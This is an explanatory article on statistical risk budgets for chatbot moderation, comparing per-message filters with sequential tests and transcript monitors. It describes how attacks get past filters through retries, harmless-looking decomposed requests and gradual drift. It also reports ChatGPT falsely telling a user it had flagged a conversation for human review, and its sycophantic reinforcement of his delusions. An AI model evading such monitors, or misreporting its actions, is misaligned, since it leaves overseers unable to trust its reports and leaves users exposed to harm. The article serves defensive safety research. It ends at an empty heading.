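# Conversation-level risk budgets for AI dialogue: sequential testing compared with message-by-message moderation

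## What a conversation-level risk budget is

A conversation-level risk budget is a limit on error or harm that a chatbot's operator sets for a whole conversation, and that the conversation uses up turn by turn. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. Most chatbot safeguards check one message or reply at a time, but the operator usually wants to know about the whole conversation, such as whether a harmless user was cut off at any point or a malicious one obtained dangerous instructions. Since the 1940s, statisticians have worked on a similar problem called sequential testing, in which data arrive piece by piece and someone has to decide after each piece whether to stop. Their tools seem well suited to dialogue, though how well they fit depends on which error the operator wants to limit and on what information the safeguard retains from one turn to the next.

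### One message, one score, one threshold

The usual safeguard is a message-level filter, which scores each message and applies the same threshold every time to decide whether to flag it. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a free service of this kind for developers. For a piece of text or an image, it returns an overall flag and thirteen scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harmful content, such as harassment, self-harm or violence. A still from a war film, for example, scores 0.86 for violence and is flagged. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, and warns that those policies may need recalibration as the underlying model changes. Developers therefore choose the threshold and what to do when a message crosses it.

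That choice can go wrong in two ways. The safeguard can act against a harmless conversation, which is a false alarm, or fail to act before the user gets harmful help, which is a missed attack. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) measures both per conversation. Its false refusal rate is the share of harmless conversations that the safeguard halts, and its attack success rate is the share of malicious conversations in which the user sees at least one harmful response. The null hypothesis is that the conversation is harmless. A statistical test assumes this until the evidence against it is strong enough, so a false alarm is a rejection of the null hypothesis when it is true.

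### Twenty turns

If a filter has a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn and the turns are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a harmless 20-turn dialogue is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18.2%. For T turns and a per-turn rate a, the probability is 1 − (1 − a)^T.

If a malicious user makes 20 independent attempts against a filter that stops 95% of harmful requests, the probability that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so at least one gets through about 64% of the time. A 95% catch rate is realistic for a good filter. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) raised the share of refused jailbreak attempts (attempts to get a model past its safeguards) from 14% to over 95% in *Constitutional Classifiers*, using attempts they had kept out of the training data.

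| Turns | At least one false alarm, at 1% per turn | At least one harmful request passes, at 5% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 92.3% |

When an operator sets the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate per message, the false-alarm rate per conversation still depends on how long people talk, which the operator does not control.

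The 64% also assumes that the filter refuses only the flagged message and leaves the conversation open, so the user can try again. If the first flag closed the conversation instead, the attacker would get only one attempt, and the attack success rate would fall from 64% to 5% with no change in the classifier. However, 18.2% of harmless users would lose the whole conversation, where before they would have seen a refusal or two, and an attacker could still open a new conversation. Both attack success rates also assume that requests look harmful when they arrive. If the user splits the task into parts that each look harmless, the classifier's 95% detection rate no longer applies.

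The unit also matters when reading published rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on production traffic. If queries are independent, that rate would flag 1.0% of 20-query conversations at least once, though some flags would presumably be deserved. The same arithmetic applies when several filters check a single message. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, puts the combined false-alarm rate of seven independent layers at 7.8%, which it calls unacceptable for a public service.

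How bad an 18.2% false-alarm rate is depends on the base rate, the share of conversations that are malicious. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000, then 10 of every 10,000 conversations are malicious, and with 20 turns per conversation the filter raises a false alarm in about 1,800 of the other 9,990. Even if it catches all 10 malicious conversations, only about 1 in 180 of the conversations it interrupts is malicious.

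### When the turns are not independent

Assuming that messages are independent makes the sums easy, but in real conversations they mostly aren't. A nurse who asks about overdoses at turn 3 will probably ask about them again at turn 4, and a filter that flagged the first question is likely to flag the second.

If the filter's 20 decisions always agree, the rate per conversation equals the rate per turn, which is 1% for false alarms and 5% for harmful requests that pass. If no conversation has more than one error, the per-turn rates add up to 20% and 100%. So 18.2% is close to the worst case for false alarms, while 64% is near the middle of the 5% to 100% range for harmful requests that pass.

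Differences between users have a similar effect. Suppose 5% of harmless users discuss a sensitive subject and set off the filter on a fifth of their turns, while the other 95% never set it off. The average false-alarm rate is still 1% per turn, but only 4.9% of 20-turn conversations contain a false alarm, because the alarms are concentrated among a few users.

In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated a trial in which researchers check the results 20 times and declare success once the estimated probability that the treatment is better passes 97.5%. For a useless treatment, a single check would produce a false success about 2.5% of the time, and 20 independent checks would raise that to 40%. The simulated rate was about 13.5%, more than five times the rate for a single check. It was lower than 40% because each check reuses the data from earlier ones,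 so the results are correlated.

In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) measured how closely each turn resembles the one before it, using 66 metrics on 202 conversations between people and chatbots. The average correlation ranged from −0.39, for a metric built from differences between turns, to 0.92, for a running total. Three sets of turn-by-turn labels, one of which marked malicious turns, had median correlations of 0.35, 0.31 and 0.16. The corpus covers only four German-speaking users, one of whom supplied 79% of the turns. The metrics are also not moderation scores, so these numbers should not be used in the formula for a particular filter. An operator would have to measure the correlation on its own traffic, and separately for attacks, since an attacker who changes approach after every refusal makes successive attempts less alike.

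### Three quantities that share the name "budget"

A budget can be an allowance of false alarms. The standard form is what statisticians call a level-α sequential test. As *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines it, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm, at any time, is at most α as long as the null hypothesis is true:

P(an alarm at some turn t ≥ 1) ≤ α.

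If α is 1%, a harmless conversation has at most a 1% chance of being interrupted, whether it runs for 20 turns or 200. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) recommends a looser version of the same limit, in which developers tune the system on labelled conversations so that it flags less than a chosen share of the harmless ones.

A budget can also cap the rate of missed attacks. Zhang and colleagues let the operator pick a proportion γ, say 95%, and then set the threshold from past malicious conversations so that a new one of the same kind has at least that probability of ending before the user sees anything harmful. The budget is the remaining 1 − γ. This cap does not limit how often harmless users are interrupted, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a system can meet it trivially by halting every conversation before it starts. A safeguard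 that never acts likewise meets any cap on false alarms, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

In the third usage, the budget is an allowance of harm or of disclosed information. Mishra and colleagues keep a running tally of what the model has revealed about each person or organisation, with weights that rise from 0.05 for a public attribute to 0.35 for a restricted one. This tally measures what has already happened in one conversation, and an innocent user can raise it. The two error allowances, by contrast, are probabilities over many conversations, so a 1% false-alarm allowance can't be measured within a single one. "Using up" such a budget means that the rule has already allocated part of the permitted probability to earlier turns.

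### Setting an error rate and accumulating evidence

A system can set an error rate for the whole conversation without accumulating evidence across its turns, and vice versa.

The simplest way to set a false-alarm rate for a whole conversation is to raise the threshold at which the filter acts on each turn. If the false-alarm rate is 0.05% per turn, the chance of any false alarm over 20 turns is at most 1%, however the turns are correlated. The filter carries no information from one turn to the next. Zhang and colleagues use a more refined method that shares this property. One of their scores measures how far the latest prompt or reply lies from the five most similar ones in a collection of harmless turns. The score at turn 20 does not depend on turns 1 to 19, but the guarantee on missed attacks covers the whole conversation.

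*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores each turn's risk, subtracts the average score for harmless conversations, and adds the result to a running sum that never drops below zero, a method called CUSUM. Several mildly suspicious turns can thus trigger an alarm that none of them would trigger alone. But the design sets no limit on false alarms in advance. The false-alarm rates, between 6.6% and 8.0% on three benchmarks, were measured afterwards and could differ for another population of users.

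The difference matters most for attacks in which each turn is only weak evidence. Suppose every turn is twice as probable under an attack as in a harmless conversation, which is a likelihood ratio of two. One such turn doesn't justify interrupting anyone. But if each turn adds independent evidence, ten turns together have a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, enough to raise a base rate of 1 in 1,000 to roughly even odds. A filter that judges each turn separately only ever has a ratio of two to work with, and a threshold low enough to catch such turns would also catch a great many harmless ones. A running sum with an arbitrary cutoff can detect the attack, but nobody knows in advance how often it will interrupt harmless people.

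### Where sequential testing came from

Sequential tests are relevant here mainly because they do both jobs at once. Abraham Wald developed the best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test, in the United States during the Second World War for industrial quality control. An inspector examines items one by one and stops as soon as the evidence for a good or a bad batch is strong enough, often well before a sample of fixed size would be complete. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* recounts that the test never spread widely in clinical trials, possibly because it can run on indefinitely when the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. Clinical trials still had their own version of the 20-turn problem. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, noted that researchers were analysing their results every four to six months,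 often with no stopping rule, and that every extra analysis raised the chance of a spurious success. For up to ten analyses, Pocock advised stopping only for a difference significant at the 1% level. Later methods such as alpha spending divide a fixed false-alarm probability among the successive looks, which are the occasions when someone compares the evidence with the boundary.

A dialogue is similar in that evidence arrives gradually, each turn is another chance to check it, and waiting has a downside. But some chatbot users choose their messages to fool the test, a problem that doesn't arise with machine parts or patients.

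A sequential safeguard for dialogue scores each turn, using either the latest message alone or the transcript so far. An accumulation rule combines the scores into a running measure of evidence. A stopping boundary sets the level of evidence at which the system acts, and it may stay fixed or change from turn to turn. The boundary is chosen to limit a particular error, either false alarms or missed attacks, or, in a system that budgets harm, to keep harm within an allowance. When the evidence reaches the boundary, the system can respond by issuing a warning, refusing the request, switching to a stricter model or ending the conversation. In the example of the 20 harmful requests, the choice of response accounts for the whole gap between 64% and 5%.

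## How harm passes filters that judge one message at a time

Harm gets past a message-level filter mainly through repetition, composition and drift. In repetition, a user keeps trying until the filter or the model makes a mistake. In composition, a user collects a harmful result in parts that each look harmless. In drift, a conversation gradually becomes harmful although nobody is attacking the system. A single conversation can involve all three, but they need different remedies. Repetition requires error rates that allow for the number of turns, composition requires a score that accounts for earlier messages, and drift requires a rule that accumulates weak signals.

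Most experiments on the subject measure how often a model gives harmful help without a separate filter. The results are an imperfect guide to what a message-level filter would miss, because the model's refusals can draw on the whole conversation, while the filter checks each message alone.

### Repetition

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so they may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an old open model. The model gave no harmful answers when they sent each request once, but when they sent each one 100 times without changing a word, half of the requests got at least one answer that a larger model judged harmful.

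If all the requests were equally hard, a success rate of about 0.7% per try would produce that result. At that rate, a test that sends each of the 50 requests once has a 71% chance of recording no successes.

However, the result depends heavily on the judge. A cruder check, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave 100% instead of 50%, and some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. For one attack method that Nguyen and colleagues tested separately, the two judges gave success rates of 96.0% and 2.7%. Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful will find at least one "success" among 100 harmless replies 63% of the time, so even the 50% may be too high.

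The earlier formula for repeated tries assumes that every request is equally likely to get through. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, drop that assumption. In their model, each harmful request has its own success probability per try, which comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of requests that an attacker gets through within N tries is approximately

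1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. With equal difficulty, the share of requests still holding out shrinks exponentially as the tries mount up. With unequal difficulty it shrinks much more slowly, because the requests that survive the early tries tend to be the hard ones.

Suppose that 5% of harmful requests pass on a single try, as in the earlier 20-turn example, but that difficulty varies, with α = 0.2 and β = 3.8. Twenty tries then get 32% of requests through instead of 64%, and a thousand tries get 68% through instead of practically all of them. Repetition still works, but with diminishing returns. Using this model and 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues estimated success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

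Attackers in real conversations rarely send the same words 100 times, since they can learn from each refusal. Even so, *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that some published multi-turn attacks lost much of their advantage when every attack had the same allowance of turns and retries. The reported success rates therefore partly reflect how much searching each attacker could do.

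An operator can account for repeated attempts by setting error rates for the number of tries a conversation allows. To cut the attacker's 64% chance of success over 20 tries to 5%, the filter would have to stop 99.74% of harmful requests instead of 95%, so the operator would need to lower its threshold. But keeping false alarms to 1% of harmless 20-turn conversations would require a higher threshold. To meet both targets, the operator needs a better classifier or has to allow fewer tries, for instance by closing the conversation after several flags.

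### Composition

In composition no single turn contains the error, so lowering the error rate per turn doesn't help much. Mishra and colleagues call the result conversational risk accumulation and define it formally. Take a conversation S with turns t₁ to tₙ, and a score g(tᵢ) between 0 and 1 that depends on turn i alone. The conversation shows conversational risk accumulation if it meets three conditions:

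1. The conversation as a whole violates the policy, written y(S) = 1.
2. Every turn scores below the turn threshold τ, so max g(tᵢ) < τ.
3. Some score G, which takes the earlier turns into account, reaches a session threshold θ at one or more turns, so max G(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ.

The second condition makes the definition depend on a particular filter. A better classifier may flag a conversation that another misses, and that conversation would then no longer count. The third condition excludes almost nothing on its own, because a G that always gives the maximum score meets it for every conversation. It becomes useful only if G must also stay below θ in harmless conversations.

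Mishra and colleagues list five ways risk can accumulate. A user can split a prohibited procedure into innocuous questions (decomposition), wear down the model's refusals, gather harmless facts about a person until they amount to a profile, shift the aim of the conversation step by step, or plant misleading text that later replies rely on. Their first benchmark has 1,200 eight-turn conversations generated from templates, half harmful and half harmless but on the same topics. Because the conversations are artificial, the benchmark can be used to compare detectors but not to estimate how common such conversations are.

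Adding up message scores doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Suppose that question A appears in 10% of harmless conversations and 10% of malicious ones, and that the same is true of question B. Each question then has a likelihood ratio of one, which is no evidence of malice, and adding such scores together still gives no evidence. But if both questions appear together in only 1% of harmless conversations and in 10% of malicious ones, the pair has a likelihood ratio of ten, which a filter can detect only by scoring the two questions together.

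Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) compare whole and divided requests most directly in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, which introduces a benchmark called HarmAmp. They kept a harmful goal only if it required substantial help from the model, called for something usable such as working code or a finished document, and fell naturally into at least three stages. They tested 132 of these goals in two ways. In the single-turn version, one message states the entire goal. In the multi-turn version, another model, Qwen3-14B, plays the user and follows a plan, typically of about four steps, adapting its messages to the replies. They used an automated classifier, WildGuard, to determine whether the model had given harmful help.

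Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help with 13 of the 132 goals in the single-turn version and 114 in the multi-turn version. The count rose from 1 to 56 for Qwen3-4B and from 0 to 19 for GPT-5-mini.

The differences are large, but the two versions differ in more than the number of turns. The single message states the goal openly, and the individual steps don't have to, so some of the increase may come from concealment that would also work within one message. The benchmark also leaves out goals that don't divide into stages, the users are simulated, and WildGuard may count help with one step as harmful even when the user is still far from the goal. The comparison didn't include a message-level filter. Guo and colleagues did test several existing guard classifiers, but these read the dialogue so far, and they reduced the harm without eliminating it.

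### How much of the multi-turn effect is repetition?

A four-turn conversation gives the attacker four chances, even if splitting the request across turns doesn't help. An experiment therefore shows that conversation history matters only if the conversation produces more harm than four separate attempts would.

In *Alignment Is Local*, An, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a phone through its screen, using three recent commercial models. Their 43 harmful cases each pair a screenshot with an unsafe outcome, such as disclosing someone else's data or confirming a transfer without informed consent. For each case, they sent four separate requests, each in a fresh conversation, and ran two four-turn conversations that escalated towards the same outcome. They ran the resulting 172 separate requests and 86 conversations on each model both with and without a short safety instruction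 in the system prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the replies first, and two researchers then reviewed every verdict.

With the safety instruction in place, the success rate on all three models was about 20 points higher in the four-turn conversations than for separate requests. The table shows these results alongside those from HarmAmp and the rate that four independent tries would give.

| Study | Model | One try | Four independent tries (calculated) | Observed in multi-turn conversations |
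|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 33.9% | 86.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 3.0% | 42.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.4% |
| An and colleagues | Qwen3.7-Plus | 37.2% | 84.4% | 58.1% |
| An and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.8% | 66.3% | 44.2% |
| An and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.5% | 46.6% | 34.9% |

In HarmAmp, repeating the whole request four times would produce far less harm than the multi-turn conversations did. This holds even for GPT-5-mini, which had no single-turn successes in 132 goals but whose true rate could be as high as about 2.2%. Four tries at that rate would succeed 8.7% of the time, still below the 14.4% observed in the multi-turn conversations.

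In the phone study, four independent tries would do better than the escalating conversations did, so repetition alone could explain the 20-point rise. This comparison doesn't rule out an effect of conversation history, because cases differ in difficulty, which lowers the true figure for four tries, and because the early turns of an escalating conversation may not ask for the whole outcome.

Without the safety instruction, the rate still rose by 19.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 22.7 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rise does not show that conversation wears down the instruction in particular. The rate for Qwen3.7-Plus rose by only 2.4 points, but it started at 76.7% and had little room to go higher.

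An and colleagues also compared separate requests that named the harmful aim with requests that concealed it. Under the safety instruction, concealed requests succeeded more often on all three models, by 9.3, 3.5 and 3.5 percentage points. Without the instruction, the direction of the difference varied by model. This fits the idea that safeguards respond mainly to intent that users state, the weakness that composition exploits. But the study had only 86 requests of each kind, so a gap of 3.5 points amounts to three requests.

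Some evidence also suggests that conversation history often adds little to an attack. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 human-written attacks on a payment agent from a public contest with cash prizes. The replays used 14 models and sent either the attacker's last message alone or the full sequence of messages. History greatly helped one family of attacks but didn't help most of the others. At one of the contest's policy levels, 103 related attempts produced 111 of the 113 forbidden transfers in the multi-turn replays.

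Helpfully, this study needs no judge, because its main measure is whether money moved. However, Uchibeke works for the company behind the payment control that the benchmark evaluates. Replayed messages also can't adapt to new replies, which probably makes the history look less useful than it would be to a live attacker. Finally, a forbidden transfer is a single action, so it leaves less room for composition than a long document or a computer program.

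Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, likewise found that, on average, about half of an attacker's messages were enough to make the same progress as the full conversation. This suggests that many of the earlier turns in a successful attack are spent searching for an approach that works. The evidence therefore supports composition well for tasks that divide naturally into parts, but much more weakly as a general explanation of why multi-turn attacks succeed.

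### When each reply becomes less safe than the last

Comparing the share of harmful replies at each turn also helps separate repetition from an effect of conversation history. If every turn is just another try with the same chance of error, that share stays the same throughout the conversation.

Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured that share in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* and found that it rose steeply. They tested three open models, Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful aim. The only judge was Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter classifier that labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

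Depending on the model and the request, 85% to 100% of responses were safe at the first reply, 38% to 61% at the sixth, and 15% to 44% at the 51st. For the sixth reply, Salmani and Lewis followed every branch of a tree in which each message had two possible continuations. For the 51st, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each combination of model and request.

The simulated user's messages did not become more openly harmful over the same stretch. Llama Guard rated roughly half or more of them safe in the later part of the conversations, while the model's replies kept getting worse. A filter that read only the user's messages would have missed much of this harm. However, Salmani and Lewis point out that some of the messages rated safe may still have pursued the harmful aim indirectly.

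The 2,500 conversations per combination make the rates precise, but only for the study's two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. The lowest rate, 15%, came from Gemma on the medical request, while the lowest on the weapons request was 36%. The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so many of the later replies follow a transcript that already contains harmful help. A safeguard that ended the conversation at the first unsafe reply would prevent most of the decline.

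Llama Guard may also be more likely to flag a reply when hostile messages surround it. Salmani and Lewis do not claim to have isolated the cause, and repetition, length and the model's earlier concessions all increase together in their design. The results are hard to explain by repetition with a constant error rate, but they don't establish which part of the history is responsible.

### Drift

The best-documented case of drift involves Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user who spent nearly a month in 2025 in a delusional spiral. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI that January (Fortune, 2025), analysed more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. When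 Brooks wanted to report the conversation, ChatGPT replied that it had already flagged it for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this.

OpenAI had tools that could have flagged the messages. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed classifiers for emotional well-being and made them public in March 2025, without committing to use them. Adler later ran some of them on parts of the transcripts. In one sample of 200 messages, they marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and, according to Futurism, more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness.

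Unlike composition, where each turn looks harmless, this case repeatedly triggered a classifier that reads one message at a time. But a single flag for agreement means very little, because chatbots agree with people all the time. Suppose the same classifier flags 20% of replies in ordinary conversations. If flags were independent, an operator that acted on the first one would interrupt 99% of ordinary conversations within 20 replies. Over 200 replies, however, an ordinary conversation would collect about 40 flags and one like Brooks's about 170. Counting flags would easily distinguish the two, even if neighbouring replies are fairly alike.

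The 20% is only an assumption, and the conclusion depends on it. If the classifiers also flag 80% of replies in ordinary conversations, the count is much less informative. A single extreme case can't establish the rate for ordinary conversations, and Adler examined this one knowing how it had ended. The case shows that per-message signals can be plentiful in a harmful conversation, but it can't be used to estimate how often a rule that adds them up would raise false alarms.

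*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of chatbot interfaces, suggests that the problem extends beyond one user and one model. ChatGPT-5 showed less sycophancy and delusion reinforcement than ChatGPT-4o, but updated models still showed substantial levels of harmful behaviour. Conversations with nearly the same overall intensity often differed greatly from turn to turn, so an alarm based on a running total might sound early in one and late in another. Behaviour also reversed completely between two tests of the same developer interface, two months apart, so an operator who had set a boundary using the earlier conversations would have had to set it again.

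There is less evidence on whether drift requires repeated correction. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, reports 27 conversations of 12 turns each, with nine simulated users under three conditions. Compared with no intervention, periodic prompts to keep the model grounded reduced its endorsement of unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4. A single safety instruction did about as well, differing by only 0.03 points. Repeated prompts might do better if drift builds up over many turns, but nine simulated users and 12 turns are too few to tell, and Brooks's conversation went on for weeks.

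Drift also changes what the test has to detect. A conversation is malicious from the first turn if the user arrives with a harmful plan, but a drifting conversation may be harmless for hundreds of turns before it goes wrong. The null hypothesis is therefore true at first and false later, and the safeguard has to detect the change without letting the long harmless beginning offset later evidence of harm.

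## Scoring the latest message or the whole transcript

A filter that reads only the latest message can't detect a harmful task whose parts all look harmless, so the obvious remedy is to let it read more. A capable model that rereads the entire conversation at every turn is an alternative to a risk budget, because it can judge the conversation directly instead of adding up risk across messages. This approach does well in some tests and badly in others, depending on the model and how the researchers built the test.

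### What the score can draw on

At each turn, a safeguard can score the latest message, the latest exchange (the message and the model's reply), the whole transcript so far, or a compact state it updates as the conversation goes on.

Scoring the exchange helps because a reply can be harmful even when the question looked innocent. In the long conversations that Salmani and Lewis simulated, the replies kept getting less safe while many of the user's messages still passed as safe. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes an open classifier that scores both requests and responses in 14 categories of harm. It returns continuous scores instead of written verdicts, so a review team can pick a threshold that fits its "false-positive budget". That threshold limits false alarms per request or response, and a conversation contains many of these.

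A safeguard that reads the whole transcript can judge either whether the conversation is malicious or whether the latest message is harmful given what came before. These judgments can differ. If a user asks for something dangerous at turn 2 and then talks about cooking for ten turns, the conversation still contains a malicious request, but the latest message is fine. *TRACE* (2026) adapts Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta originally released for single messages, to judge the latest message in context. After every reply, the classifier receives the full conversation and a reminder that a message which looks benign alone is unsafe if the conversation is heading towards harm. It judges only the last message, and a refusal replaces any reply that it flags.

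If xₜ is everything said in turn t, a message-level or exchange-level score is f(xₜ) and a transcript score is F(x₁, …, xₜ). A design that carries a state computes hₜ = U(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) and scores hₜ. Rereading the whole transcript at every turn of a 20-turn conversation means reading 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 turns of text, and for 50 turns the total is 1,275. Carrying a state avoids this rereading, but later scores can't use anything the state has dropped.

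### Why there might be nothing to add up

If a model could read the transcript and return the correct probability that the conversation is malicious, that probability would already reflect every earlier clue. The model would account for two questions that are suspicious only in combination, and it could give little weight to a long harmless beginning if the conversation later drifts.

Adding up scores that each cover the whole transcript counts the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose a user asks one odd question at turn 3, the model assigns a 0.3 probability of malice, and nothing in the next seven turns changes it. The scores for turns 3 to 10 add up to 2.4 because the same clue is counted eight times. A running total makes sense when each score covers only new material.

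The same point holds for likelihood ratios (LR). The ratio for a whole transcript is the product of the ratios for its turns, each taken given the turns before it:

LR(x₁, …, xₜ) = LR(x₁) · LR(x₂ | x₁) · … · LR(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

A model that read the transcript perfectly would in effect have done this multiplication already, so the case against a separate accumulation rule depends on how close real models come to that.

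### Monitors that reread

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) tests rereading on the kind of attack that message-level filters handle worst. Its DecomposedHarm benchmark has 4,634 tasks that split a goal into subtasks which look harmless separately. A monitor, separate from the model doing the work, judges each new subtask together with all the earlier ones. The best version, an inexpensive model with a carefully written prompt, reached a defence success rate of 93%. It beat o3-mini, a more expensive reasoning model, and remained effective when attackers mixed unrelated tasks into the sequence.

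The 93% catch rate applies to whole tasks, so it doesn't fall with each turn as a 95% catch rate per message does. It does fall if the attacker can start over. An attacker who tried three independent ways of splitting the same goal would get through about 20% of the time. Like any catch rate, the figure needs a false-alarm rate beside it, particularly for harmless work that looks like an attack when read as a sequence, such as a security engineer testing their own company's network.

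Anthropic has put a transcript monitor into production. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model that held the conversation also assesses it. After each reply, the system appends a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude briefly states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. The model's computations on the conversation are still in memory (the KV cache), so it doesn't need to process the text again.

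With false positives held to 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones among them. If that 1% is a rate per conversation and 1 conversation in 1,000 is malicious, about 1 flag in 14 would be correct, compared with 1 in 180 in the earlier example of a message-level filter over 20 turns.

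The percentages measure agreement with another classifier, however. A conversation that both of them miss doesn't lower the score.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports further results from Anthropic's work in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). Self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation, whereas some separate safety classifiers use nearly a quarter of the system's computing power. At the same 1% false-positive rate, recall (the share of harmful conversations caught) rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. This directly supports the view that a sufficiently capable model can do the job, but it also suggests that small models may be unreliable. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, recall on the missing category hardly fell.

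O'Shei (2026), a developer, objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that the model has to report on itself just after a user has talked it into helping. The objection is reasonable, since whatever persuaded the model is still in the transcript. But some research suggests that models recognise harmful content better when they evaluate it than when they write it. The 78% doesn't settle the matter, because in some of the flagged conversations Claude refused and so hadn't been persuaded. The catch rate among conversations where the model gave harmful help would be more useful.

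Self-assessment also did poorly at blocking attacks in real time. According to 凤凰网, it lowered the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which wording had triggered a block and try another. Anthropic instead runs it in the background and groups the flags by organisation every night, and accounts with several high-risk flags in a day go to a safety team. The system therefore adds up evidence across an organisation's conversations rather than across the turns of a single conversation.

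Mishra and colleagues tested rereading by giving full transcripts to GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model. On 240 eight-turn test conversations, it scored every harmful conversation above every harmless one. They consider this too slow and expensive to deploy, at about $0.0003 and one to three seconds per conversation. But a million conversations would cost $300, or roughly $1,350 if the model reread each one after every turn, which many operators could afford. The delay is probably the more serious problem for a safeguard that has to act before the user sees the reply.

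### Ranking conversations and setting a threshold

Most of these studies report a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one malicious and one harmless conversation at random. AUROC is the probability that the malicious one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ · P(S⁺ = S⁻).

A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0. A value below 0.5 means harmless conversations tend to score higher than harmful ones. The measure depends only on how the detector ranks conversations, so it requires no threshold and doesn't change with the base rate.

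Two small classifiers did almost perfectly when they read whole transcripts from a synthetic test set in CRA-Bench, a benchmark that Mishra and colleagues generated from templates. Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) scored 0.996 and Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion) scored 0.992. On conversations that Mishra and colleagues describe as human-written, the smaller Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, while Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695 despite having the same access to the history.

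The human-written set has 750 attacks from the CoSafe dataset and 222 harmless chats from ShareGPT, all with three user turns. A classifier might partly be telling the two collections apart rather than detecting attacks, so Qwen3Guard's 0.997 may be too high. Llama Guard 3's poor result is harder to explain this way, because any difference in style between the collections should have made its task easier.

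In the same table, both classifiers have a false-alarm rate of 100% at the threshold that catches 90% of attacks. For Qwen3Guard, that rate and the AUROC can't both be right if they describe the same scores. If every harmless conversation reaches the threshold, at least a tenth of the attacks score no higher than the lowest-scoring harmless conversation, and AUROC can be at most 0.95. Either the threshold came from somewhere else or one of the numbers is wrong, so an operator can learn little about Qwen3Guard from the 100% figure.

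A good ranking also doesn't guarantee a good threshold. Mishra and colleagues trained their own detector, CRA-Net, on synthetic conversations and applied it to the human-written set, where it reached an AUROC of 0.919. But the threshold they had chosen on synthetic data, which was supposed to catch 90% of attacks, caught only 21% and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. This failure of the error rate to carry over to new conversations is a serious problem for any budget meant to guarantee an error rate.

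### Does more history help?

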